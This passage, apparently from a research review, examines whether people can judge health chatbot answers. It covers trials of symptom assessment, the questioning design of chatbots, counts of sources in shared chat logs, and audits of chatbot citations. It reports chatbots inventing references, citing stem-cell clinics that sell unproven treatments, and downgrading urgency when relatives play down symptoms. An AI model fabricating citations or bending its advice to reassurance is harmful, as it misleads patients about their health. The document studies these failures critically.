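The second participant had little reason to doubt the advice. Lying in a dark room is a sensible suggestion for a migraine, and a link to a good page about migraines might have made the answer more convincing without making it any safer. The participant needed context more than a source. With a one-sentence warning that a sudden, severe headache needs an ambulance, they could have noticed that the advice didn't fit their symptoms. Following the advice would count as over-reliance because it was wrong, but reading it more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

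Users could sometimes correct a chatbot's mistake. In a scenario about renal colic, the pain that kidney stones cause, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Whether a lack of means explains the result

The largest loss in the trial came from participants leaving out correct suggestions, which is under-reliance, so over-reliance can't explain it. Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69% under the trial's rules, twice what participants scored. The rules were generous to anyone who did this, but the comparison still makes it hard to argue that participants believed the chatbots too readily.

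The result fits the idea that chatbot users lacked the means to judge what they were told. They got a couple of suggestions, most of them wrong, and did little better than chance at choosing between them. The control group often ended up on the NHS website, whose publisher they knew, and was better at naming conditions.

But the trial can't show that missing provenance or context was the cause, because it didn't vary either. A chatbot and an NHS page differ in many other ways. For instance, the page may list warning signs in a fixed order or let people browse several conditions at their own pace. People in the control group could also rely on their own knowledge or ask someone.

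Participants might have left out a correct suggestion for other reasons. Some may have noticed a mistake, such as the Australian phone number, and distrusted everything else. Others may have written down only the condition that decided their choice, or hurried through a task that paid £2.25. These last two reasons don't easily explain why the control group did better, since it had the same question and pay, but they could partly explain why participants left out so many correct suggestions.

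The results for Command R+ hint that finding sources is not enough. It searched the web and mentioned a relevant condition at least as often as the other two models, but its users named fewer relevant conditions on average than users of either one. Bean and colleagues didn't compare people who saw sources with people who didn't, so this result isn't evidence against showing sources.

The team also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which it told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients consulted the same three chatbots and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They may have described the symptoms more fully. GPT-4o probably also used some of its medical knowledge despite the instruction, which would have helped it recognise a good suggestion. If so, knowledge can make up for missing sources, but this doesn't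 help someone who consults a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

As in Ramesh and colleagues' study, the illnesses were imaginary. They were also mostly common ones, and people might do differently with rare ones.

### Trials with newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024, and current models are much more capable. But better medical knowledge could add only about five points, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario. The rest of the gap arose in the conversations between people and chatbots. A newer model might narrow it by asking better questions or by making clear which suggestion is most likely, but only tests with people can establish whether it would. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do, and say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical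 tests would mean better results for users.

There is more room for improvement in choosing the right level of care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models chose correctly in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. The Oxford figures are slightly below both ranges.

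Newer models still depend heavily on the information they are given. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, researchers took the records of 160 patients with low back pain and first gave each model only the patient's main complaint. ChatGPT 5.1 made the right triage decision in 75.6% of cases, and DeepSeek V3.2 in 84.4%. After the researchers added the answers to a structured questionnaire, the figures rose to 93.1% and 90.6%. Because no patients typed to the models themselves, the study measures only how missing details affect the models' accuracy.

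Some details make a model's advice worse. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, which advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when friends or family played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, with a very wide confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6). A patient who repeats a relative's reassurance may not realise that doing so has affected the answer.

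A trial in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford design with newer models. According to the registration for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases. Without help, they named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care, then answered both questions again after using either a search engine or DeepSeek V3 or R1. The registration lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

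Asking everyone twice improves on the Oxford trial because it can show how often a chatbot corrects a wrong first guess and how often it talks someone out of a right one. However, the trial that asks twice excludes people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the chatbot group who finished in under six. If hasty people make more mistakes, this could favour the chatbot.

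Another large trial with a recent system, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. One was an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions, and the other two followed a structured plan. Clinicians rated conversations with the structured versions as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's health, and their users were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Feeling prepared is useful before an appointment, where a doctor can correct mistakes, but it doesn't show whether people could recognise a wrong answer.

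### A health chatbot that asks questions first

If people leave out important details, a chatbot could ask for them, as doctors do when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors reached the finally accepted diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone.

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot of this kind, Wayfinding AI, at Google. They developed it through three rounds of interviews with 33 people with their own health questions, then compared it with an ordinary chatbot in a randomised study of another 130 people.

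In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before giving an answer. One felt "a little more confident" because the chatbot asked for more information first. That confidence may be justified if the questions improve the answer. But it comes from how the chatbot behaves, and a chatbot could ask good questions and still give a wrong answer.

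The method can easily fail. In the second round, the chatbot now gave a long answer along with its questions, and only one of ten people directly answered them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, others didn't think answering would make a difference, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. Sayres and colleagues therefore put the questions in the main column and the chatbot's best answer so far in a second column beside it. In the third round, six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column.

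The randomised study used the two-column version. Each of the 130 participants discussed their own question with both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, spending at least three minutes on each. Specific clarifying questions were included in 87.7% of Wayfinding AI's first replies, compared with 8.0% of the ordinary chatbot's. When people wanted to know the cause of their symptoms, their conversations with Wayfinding AI were also longer, averaging 4.96 turns compared with 3.29.

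Participants were more satisfied with Wayfinding AI than with the ordinary chatbot on five of six measures, including how helpful it was and how well it tailored its answers. When they compared the two directly, they preferred Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, relevance of the questions, tailoring and understanding their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose next time. The score for relevance of questions was largely to be expected, because the ordinary chatbot seldom asked any.

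In a sample conversation, someone asked Wayfinding AI for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. The chatbot asked whether they had a test result, symptoms or known conditions, or were taking any medicines. The person gave only the result, 642,000, which is above the normal range. The chatbot listed possible causes and kept asking questions. Several turns later, the person mentioned taking hydroxyurea, a drug that can lower blood cell counts. The chatbot then asked whether they had been diagnosed with a blood disorder, which is very different from having an unexplained test result. Without the later questions, the person might have left with a list of causes that didn't fit their situation.

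The study can't show that people were better at judging their answers, because Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not accuracy. They also changed the layout and the questioning together, and acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later Google study, did measure accuracy. It tested five versions of a symptom chatbot in the Fitbit app, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The app assigned people to versions at random, and 13,917 completed conversations about their own symptoms. In one version, users led the conversation, as they usually do with consumer chatbots. Two versions asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions, using an approach based on Wayfinding AI.

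Breda and colleagues compared the chatbot's suggestions with diagnoses that participants said a health professional had given them. The four versions that asked for more information were each more accurate than the one that let users lead the conversation, by about 28% on average. The top five suggestions included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly. Still, the trial is good experimental evidence that missing details make a chatbot's answers worse and that asking for them helps.

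Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or garbled information from laypeople. That explains only the cases in which the chatbot failed to mention the right condition. Better questions should make such cases rarer, but they don't help people who saw the right answer and passed over it.

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that models made fewer errors when they had authoritative clinical guidance, but still made mistakes when they lacked information about the patient's current situation. Giving the models the complete procedure made six of seven more likely to move to the next step too soon.

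Asking questions gives the chatbot more information about the user's circumstances, but the user still lacks the rest of the context. SymptomAI showed people a list of possible causes, and they still had to decide which to take seriously. Breda and colleagues scored the list but did not score what people concluded from it.

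## How often chatbot answers show evidence that users can inspect

Biswas and Lin looked at how often ordinary chatbot answers come with a source, which studies that supply their own chatbot can't show. They used records of real conversations on all kinds of subjects, from computer code to recipes, and paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message. This gave them 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

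The conversations came from two public collections. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that people had made public with a chatbot's share button. The other, WildChat, holds ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers keep the logs. The ShareChat conversations that Biswas and Lin used were in English, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok (the chatbot built into the social network X) and Perplexity (an AI search service). All the conversations date from October 2025 or earlier.

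### Mentioning a source and showing it

Biswas and Lin distinguish four things that a chatbot's answer may offer, which together they call its verification environment. They illustrate the distinction with a chatbot that is asked about a deadline and replies, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The reply mentions a notice, but the user can't read it.

| Part | In the example | What the user gets |
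|---|---|---|
| Signifier | The words "official notice" | A suggestion that evidence exists |
| Material support | A link to the notice | Something to open and read |
| Epistemic cue | "I think" or "definitely" before the date | An idea of how sure the chatbot sounds |
| Pathway | "Shall I check the notice?" | A way to ask for more |

A chatbot's answer can use wording that signals authority, such as a mention of experts, without giving evidence that users can inspect. Biswas and Lin warn that if a transparency score gave credit for both, a company could raise its score just by having its chatbot mention experts more often.

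Whether a linked page supports the claim is a separate matter, and Biswas and Lin didn't test it.

### About 24 mentions of authority for every web address

The main count included pairs in which the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the user's reply engaged with it. This left 368,644 pairs, about three-quarters of the total.

| What the answer contained | Answers | Share of qualifying pairs |
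|---|---|---|
| Authority wording | 117,715 | 31.9% |
| A written web address | 4,889 | 1.33% |
| Any inspectable evidence | 5,372 | 1.46% |

The last row also includes formatted links and any sources the platform stored separately from the text. Authority wording was about 24 times as common as a written web address.

That ratio compares two totals, so it doesn't show how many of the answers with authority wording lacked a web address. The correlation between the two features was only 0.03, which implies that a little under 2% of answers with authority wording had a web address, compared with about 1% of the rest. In these records, then, users could infer almost nothing from a mention of research or experts about whether an answer would include a web address to open.

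The count of authority wording is rough because Biswas and Lin used a detector that searches for set phrases, which makes mistakes. A pattern meant to catch "the report found", for instance, might also catch an answer that helps someone write a report. A reviewer checked about 20 of the flagged answers and agreed with the detector on 67% of them. Multiplying the flagged share, 31.9%, by 0.67 gives 21.4%, which is about 16 times the 1.33% of answers with a web address.

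Because twenty answers is a very small sample, Biswas and Lin also tried detector precisions from 0.43 to 0.85, which gave ratios of authority wording to web addresses between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1. Nobody checked how many authority phrases the detector had missed, and including those would raise the ratio.

Not every answer needs a source, so a low rate of links isn't bad in itself. But *WildClaims* (2025) examined 3,000 WildChat conversations and estimated that 18% to 51% of them, depending on the method, contained factual claims that needed verifying. Many of these claims came up when people had asked for help with something other than information, such as editing or creative writing.

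### Links that users saw but the records lost

The 1.33% figure is open to a more serious doubt because the records don't include everything that was on the screen. ShareChat has no separate field for the sources that ChatGPT or Gemini displayed, and ChatGPT accounts for 72% of its conversations. A user may have seen source buttons under an answer that ShareChat recorded only as plain text.

The privacy filter may also have removed some of the links that Biswas and Lin were trying to count. Yan and colleagues used software to remove personal information from ShareChat, and they list web addresses among the items it removes, along with names and phone numbers. Biswas and Lin don't discuss this, but one of their results suggests that some links are missing. They found written web addresses in only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, which routinely cites its sources, compared with 2.5% of the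 ChatGPT answers in WildChat.

The broader count of inspectable evidence was meant to include sources stored outside the text, but it probably missed many of them. Yan and colleagues found stored sources in 57% of Grok conversations and 49% of Perplexity conversations, nearly 17,000 conversations in all. Biswas and Lin's totals allow for at most 483 answers with inspectable evidence but no written web address. Their study excluded conversations in other languages and answers that got no reply, which would explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

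Biswas and Lin also examined Perplexity's stored sources directly. About 10% of its answers contained wording that looked like a citation, and 39.8% of those had no source in the record. That is a substantial share, but most of these answers did have a source, which is very different from a ratio of 24 to 1.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,929 answers from chatbots with web search switched on. The answers dated from March and April 2025 and came from a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Only 30% of the answers had no citation, but the share was 92% for Google's Gemini models, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 11% for Perplexity's models.

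Strauss and colleagues didn't count a citation if its number led nowhere or its page was absent from the model's search log, so users may have thought some of the 30% had sources. They also tested models through the comparison site, and the companies' own apps may display links differently. Even so, their results make it implausible that chatbots searching the web show a source in only one or two answers in a hundred.

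The 24-to-1 ratio therefore describes only the released transcripts. It is good evidence that chatbots often appeal to authority in the text of an answer without identifying a source there, but it doesn't reliably show how often users had nothing to click on. It also doesn't cover today's products, which have changed since the last transcripts were recorded.

### How users replied

Biswas and Lin had a language model sort users' replies to the answers as checking, challenging or accepting. A reply counted as checking if the user asked for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" It counted as challenging if the user said the answer was wrong or gave a different one, such as "The notice says Monday". It counted as accepting if the user carried on without doing either. A reply that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as challenging.

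Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of qualifying replies. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

This is more questioning than one might expect if people believed everything a chatbot told them. But asking "Are you sure?" adds no outside evidence, and a user who challenges an answer may be wrong. Biswas and Lin didn't establish which answers were right, so the other 71.3% isn't necessarily over-reliance, and discernment can't be calculated from their data.

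The data also don't show whether users checked an answer outside the chat. Someone who looked it up on a hospital's website and then returned with a follow-up question would count as accepting it. If they never came back, they wouldn't appear in the data, because every pair needs a reply from the user.

The model's sorting adds some error. One person sorted 650 of the replies without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but only 81% of its "accepting" labels. If many of the replies wrongly labelled "accepting" were really checks or challenges, 28.7% is too low. The review doesn't give the correct labels for those replies, and it is unclear whether a second reviewer would have sorted them the same way.

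### A minority of conversations with a lot of questioning

Users did more checking and challenging in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin found that, among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users in the tenth with the most questioning checked or challenged at least 70% of the time.

After users challenged an answer, 34.6% of their next replies were also challenges, compared with 10.1% after they accepted an answer. To test whether one challenge led to the next, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. About three-quarters of the difference remained, so most of it came from some conversations having more challenges overall, and a smaller part came from the order of replies.

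The amount of questioning also varied by subject. It was high in 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information and 5.2% of those about writing. Biswas and Lin don't explain the pattern, but users may challenge answers less on some subjects partly because those answers are harder to test. Someone whose program still crashes knows that the chatbot's fix was wrong, but someone who takes melatonin on a chatbot's advice and sleeps badly that night learns very little about whether the advice was sound.

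Some newer data show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like a document or a working app. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations than in the others, but they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points).

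Perhaps users think a polished result needs no checking. Anthropic also suggests that they may test such results elsewhere, for example by running the code, or that accuracy matters less for some of these results. Like the larger study's data, these records cover only what people typed, so they don't show whether users checked results outside the chat.

### Which answers drew more questions

Biswas and Lin also compared how users replied to different kinds of answer, adjusting for factors such as opening topic, answer length and model. They report relative risk ratios. A ratio of 1.10 for checking means that if 10 users checked for every 100 who accepted answers without a given feature, about 11 would check for every 100 who accepted answers with it.

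| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Authority wording | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| A suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| A written web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| A refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

(The figures for web addresses come from a version that adjusted for the platform and not the exact model, because so few answers contained one.)

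The association for uncertainty wording is small but fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.14. Uncertainty wording was the only feature in the overall analysis that was clearly more strongly associated with checking than with challenging, though the difference was only about 6%.

Slightly more people checked after authority wording, so it doesn't appear to have discouraged questions. Web addresses weren't associated with less questioning either. But these associations don't establish cause. A chatbot may have given a web address because the user had already been asking for evidence. Authority wording may also be more common on disputed subjects, where people would have asked more questions anyway. Experiments that deliberately vary the wording are a better guide to whether stating uncertainty helps.

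The features of an answer predicted the type of reply it received only slightly better than guessing, with a score of 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The opening topic, the kind of request and how far the conversation had progressed were somewhat better predictors, with a score of 0.592.

### What remains unknown about health answers

None of these rates is specific to health. The nearest category in Biswas and Lin is practical guidance, which combines health, fitness and self-care with tutoring and how-to advice. In that category, uncertainty wording was not associated with checking (0.99, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.09). People asking about symptoms may behave differently from people asking how to replace a tyre, so the combined result is weak evidence about either group.

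Strauss and colleagues report figures for a category that combines health with relationships. In that category, 94% of Gemini's answers and 26% of GPT-4o's lacked citations, almost the same as for all subjects. So these models don't seem to have cited sources more often for health questions, although a mistake could matter more.

Another weakness of ShareChat as a source on health is that it contains only conversations that people chose to publish. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that users probably shared the ones they thought appropriate or valuable. Few people are likely to publish a conversation about a lump or a positive test for an infection, and those who do may not be typical.

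Researchers could at least run the same analysis on health conversations alone. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) have already extracted about 11,000 health conversations from large collections of chatbot conversations, with 25,000 user messages across 21 medical specialties. They found that users sometimes left out important context, as participants in the Oxford trial did. Some also asked leading questions, which can prompt a chatbot to agree with them. A question such as "It's fine to take this with my other tablets, isn't it?" could count as checking under Biswas and Lin's rules, even though the reply may only repeat what the user hoped to hear.

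Counting authority wording in those 11,000 conversations would be fairly easy. Counting links would require records of what was on the screen, and finding out whether anyone opened them would require records of clicks, which neither ShareChat nor WildChat has.

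## Whether the sources cited in chatbot health answers support them

A link helps people judge a health answer only if it leads to a real page that supports what the chatbot wrote. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, seven researchers examined the answers of five free chatbots and the references given for them. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Some were closed, often with one correct answer, and others were open, usually asking for a list.

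Two experts in each subject rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm, and 49.6% of the answers met that definition. Ticong (2026) gives most of the counts by question type in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

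| Rating | Closed questions | Open questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 75 | 51 | 126 |
| Somewhat problematic | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Highly problematic | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Total | 125 | 125 | 250 |

The 49.6% comes from questions the researchers wrote to push chatbots towards misinformation, so it is not an error rate for ordinary questions. They acknowledge that this may have made bad answers look more common than they are. It is also not an error rate for current models, because much more capable ones have come out since February 2025.

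The difference between open and closed questions may hold for longer than the overall rate. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, points out in ScienceAlert that most real health questions are open, such as which supplements are best for overall health. But the two types of question covered different topics, which may explain some of the difference.

The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. BMJ Group also reports that the answers had few caveats, which is hard to reconcile with Ticong's count of 179 answers that recommended seeing a health professional. Perhaps the researchers didn't think such advice made the answers sound less certain. Advice to see a doctor at the end of an answer doesn't help a reader work out which of its claims are doubtful.

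### References that a model writes from memory

After each closed question, the researchers asked for ten scientific references, which they scored for accuracy and completeness. The median completeness score was 40%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and the errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that don't exist. (A score of 40% doesn't mean that the other 60% of the references were invented, because a real paper with details missing also loses marks.)

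A language model that isn't searching the web writes references as it writes everything else, by predicting likely words. A reference can therefore have a plausible title, a real journal and the name of someone who works in the field, but match no paper. Asking for exactly ten references may have made this worse, since the model had to list ten even if fewer suitable papers came up.

Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on this skin condition were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

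Giving no reference is better than inventing one. Either way, the reader has no source to check, but an invented paper also wastes the time of anyone who looks for it and may reassure other readers by making the answer look supported.

### Working links to companies that sell the treatment

Invented references should be less of a problem when a chatbot searches the web, because a search normally returns pages that exist. But a real page can still be unreliable. Researchers at a Canadian university asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" Private clinics in several countries sell unproven stem cell treatments for these conditions.

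Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 540 queries produced 5,025 links, or about nine per answer. Of these links, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses that sell treatments, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
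| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Grok did best here but worst in the *BMJ Open* audit, where 58% of its answers were problematic. BMJ Group's press release calls those answers "highly" problematic, but ScienceAlert reports 58% as the share that were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT. The two teams used different questions and probably different versions of Grok. Even so, ranking chatbots from one kind of test would be unwise.

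Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, was struck that chatbots presented information as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a reputable-looking source. Many of the clinics made claims that the evidence doesn't support, and the researchers note that such clinics often use scientific language. A clinic with a medical name is harder to recognise as a business than a shop that sells melatonin, especially when the reader sees only a small label at the end of a sentence.

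Of the links to businesses, 17.3% (about 200) went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in more searches. If so, a company can get a chatbot to cite it on a subject it doesn't work in.

These are shares of links, grouped by who runs the linked page. They don't measure how many answers repeated a clinic's claims, because an answer might link to a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven. The private market for stem cells is unusually active, so the share of commercial links is probably much lower for a question about something like a sprained ankle.

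A link to a clinic still gives the reader a name to look up, as the fact checkers Wineburg and McGrew studied would have done. If the reader trusts the clinic without looking it up, the problem is closer to over-reliance than to a lack of means to check.

### Four tests for a citation

An invented paper and a clinic's sales page are bad sources for different reasons. A citation has to pass four separate tests, applied here to the chatbot's reply about melatonin.

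| Test | How a citation could fail it | How a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Nobody ever published the trial | Click the link or search for the title |
| It is relevant | The page is about jet lag, and the reader has slept badly for months | Skim the page |
| It is credible | The page belongs to a company that sells melatonin | Look up the publisher elsewhere |
| It supports the specific claim | The page is from a public health service but recommends a lower dose | Find the passage and compare it with the reply |

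Failures further down the table generally take more work to check and are harder to notice. Anyone who clicks a dead link can see that it doesn't work. But a reader who opens a public health service's page about melatonin will probably feel reassured, and may never check the dose.

The clinic's page may fully support the chatbot's claim, because the claim came from there, and still fail another test. Even a citation that passes all four tests doesn't make the answer sound. A chatbot could cite one good trial in which melatonin worked and leave out several in which it didn't. The reader would then know where the claim came from but lack the context of the other trials.

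### How often cited pages are credible and support the answer

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) applied the last two tests. They collected 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had already debunked, 20 on each of five topics, including health. They put every claim to four chatbots with web search switched on: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, ChatGPT with GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat. They worded each claim in six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it.

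The team judged the credibility of each cited website using a Media Bias/Fact Check database that rates the reliability of about 8,000 sites. They counted government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, and left out sites with no rating.

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3, to break each answer into single factual statements. For each statement, their software picked out the five most relevant passages from the cited pages, and Llama judged whether those passages supported it, contradicted it or did neither.

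| Health claims only | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated sources that were credible | 82.4% | 77.3% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| Rated sources that were not credible | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Statements that the cited pages supported | 84.6% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 77.3% |

The chatbots almost never cited a site with a poor reputation on health, and most of the other sources had middling ratings. For each of the four chatbots, support was slightly higher on health than the chatbot's average across all topics, by about two or three points.

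The cited pages failed to support between 11% and 23% of the statements, or about two to five in an answer with 20 factual statements. An unsupported statement may still be true, since a chatbot can attach the wrong link to it. But readers can't tell which statements are unsupported without checking the sources, and GPT-5 cited an average of 20 per conversation.

Several features of the audit probably make the chatbots look better than they are. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, so a web search could find a page on exactly that question. Both versions of ChatGPT cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. A search is unlikely to find such a specific page when someone asks whether two particular medicines are safe together. Also, when part of an answer had no citation of its own, the team compared it with every source in the conversation, so a statement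 could count as supported even if the reader couldn't tell which of 20 links to open.

The study may also understate how often the sources support the chatbots' statements, because Llama received only five short passages per statement and could have missed support elsewhere on a page. Vykopal and colleagues considered human checking infeasible on this scale, and they trust the comparisons between chatbots more than the exact percentages.

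The credibility ratings would also not have captured much of what the Canadian researchers found, because Media Bias/Fact Check mainly rates news and information sites. A private stem cell clinic is unlikely to have a rating, and the team that used the ratings excluded sites without one. A chatbot could therefore have cited many clinics and kept a high score.

In about 10% of its conversations, GPT-5 switched itself into a slower "thinking" mode before answering. On health claims, 95.2% of its rated sources were credible in this mode, compared with 74.9% otherwise. The mode may not have caused this difference, because GPT-5 may have switched to it more often for claims on which good sources were easier to find. Across all topics, the share of credible sources changed little when the user believed the claim, falling from 72.8% to 69.9% for GPT-5 and staying the same for Perplexity.

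### Relevant sources and authoritative ones

A later audit applied the second test, relevance, but didn't include health questions. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots 30 questions about sports, politics, geography, science and literature in July 2025. The 270 answers contained 1,517 references. One researcher scored each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, then agreed the scores with the other. References that didn't exist or wouldn't open got the lowest score for relevance and accuracy.

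ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, with an average of 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan scored lowest, with 11.65.

| Chatbot | Relevance (of 4) | Authority (of 4) | Accuracy (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.03 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| Mistral | 3.48 | 2.36 | Not among the top three |
| ChatGPT | 3.43 | Not among the top three | 3.25 |

Qwen had the second-highest score for authority and the lowest for relevance, while Mistral had the second-highest for relevance and the lowest for authority. A reader who checked only whether the publisher was respectable would have thought well of Qwen's references, although many were beside the point or didn't work. (The scoring rule makes it impossible to say how much of Qwen's low relevance came from references that were missing altogether.)

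The number of references also varied. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1, while Claude gave exactly ten for every question, easy or hard. Ouyang and Narechania point out that this suggests a fixed setting, in which case Claude's number of references does not indicate how much evidence there is.

The researchers also watched 12 undergraduates use all nine chatbots. The students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, and nobody mentioned the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students pointed at them only about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were poor.

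The students' only task was to judge accuracy, so they might have been expected to check the links. But they had nothing to lose by being wrong about why leaves change colour, and someone worried about a drug might click more. A study of twelve students can't establish how often the public opens links. Experiments on how people respond to citations give better evidence on that.

### Good advice with weak provenance

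An answer can also be sound when its sources are poor or missing. Shah, Wells-Gatnik and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, tested this with questions about whether people with chronic kidney disease can safely try intermittent fasting. Two kidney specialists wrote 25 questions in plain language and asked ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each one twice, at least a day apart.

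The advice was mostly good. ChatGPT-5 and Claude both scored 42 out of 50 for accuracy the first time, then 46 and 44 respectively. About nine in ten answers recommended seeing a doctor before fasting, and the specialists considered none of the answers dangerous. The specialists also scored the answers with the DISCERN checklist, on which 5 is the best score.

| DISCERN item | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
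|---|---|---|
| Clear what sources it used | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Clear when the information dates from | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Details of additional sources | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Balanced and unbiased | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Refers to areas of uncertainty | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Supports shared decision-making | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Average of all 16 items | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Of the 16 items, both models scored lowest on the three about sources and dates, the ones that matter to someone checking an answer. They did well on the other items, which mostly concern what the answer covers and how fairly. A patient who followed the advice would probably have come to no harm, but would have had trouble finding out whether it was still current.

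The overall average barely reflects this. An answer that scored 1 for sources, 1 for dates and 5 on everything else would average 4.5, which is higher than either model's score. A hospital that used the average to choose a chatbot for its patients could easily pick one whose answers nobody can trace to their sources.

Even the score of 3.8 for clear sources looks generous. Shah and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the absence of explicit citations, yet under Charnock's instructions a text that mentions no sources scores 1. Perhaps some answers named an organisation or a guideline. It is hard to know how the two specialists read the question, because the team didn't measure how closely they agreed.

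Other raters have been much harsher on sources. In *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions* (Aljaafari, Aljumah and colleagues, 2026), four neurologists rated 100 answers in Arabic from January 2026. Accuracy averaged about 4.7 out of 5 and didn't differ significantly between chatbots, but for clear sources Grok scored 3.8, ChatGPT 1.6, and Gemini and DeepSeek 1.3 each.

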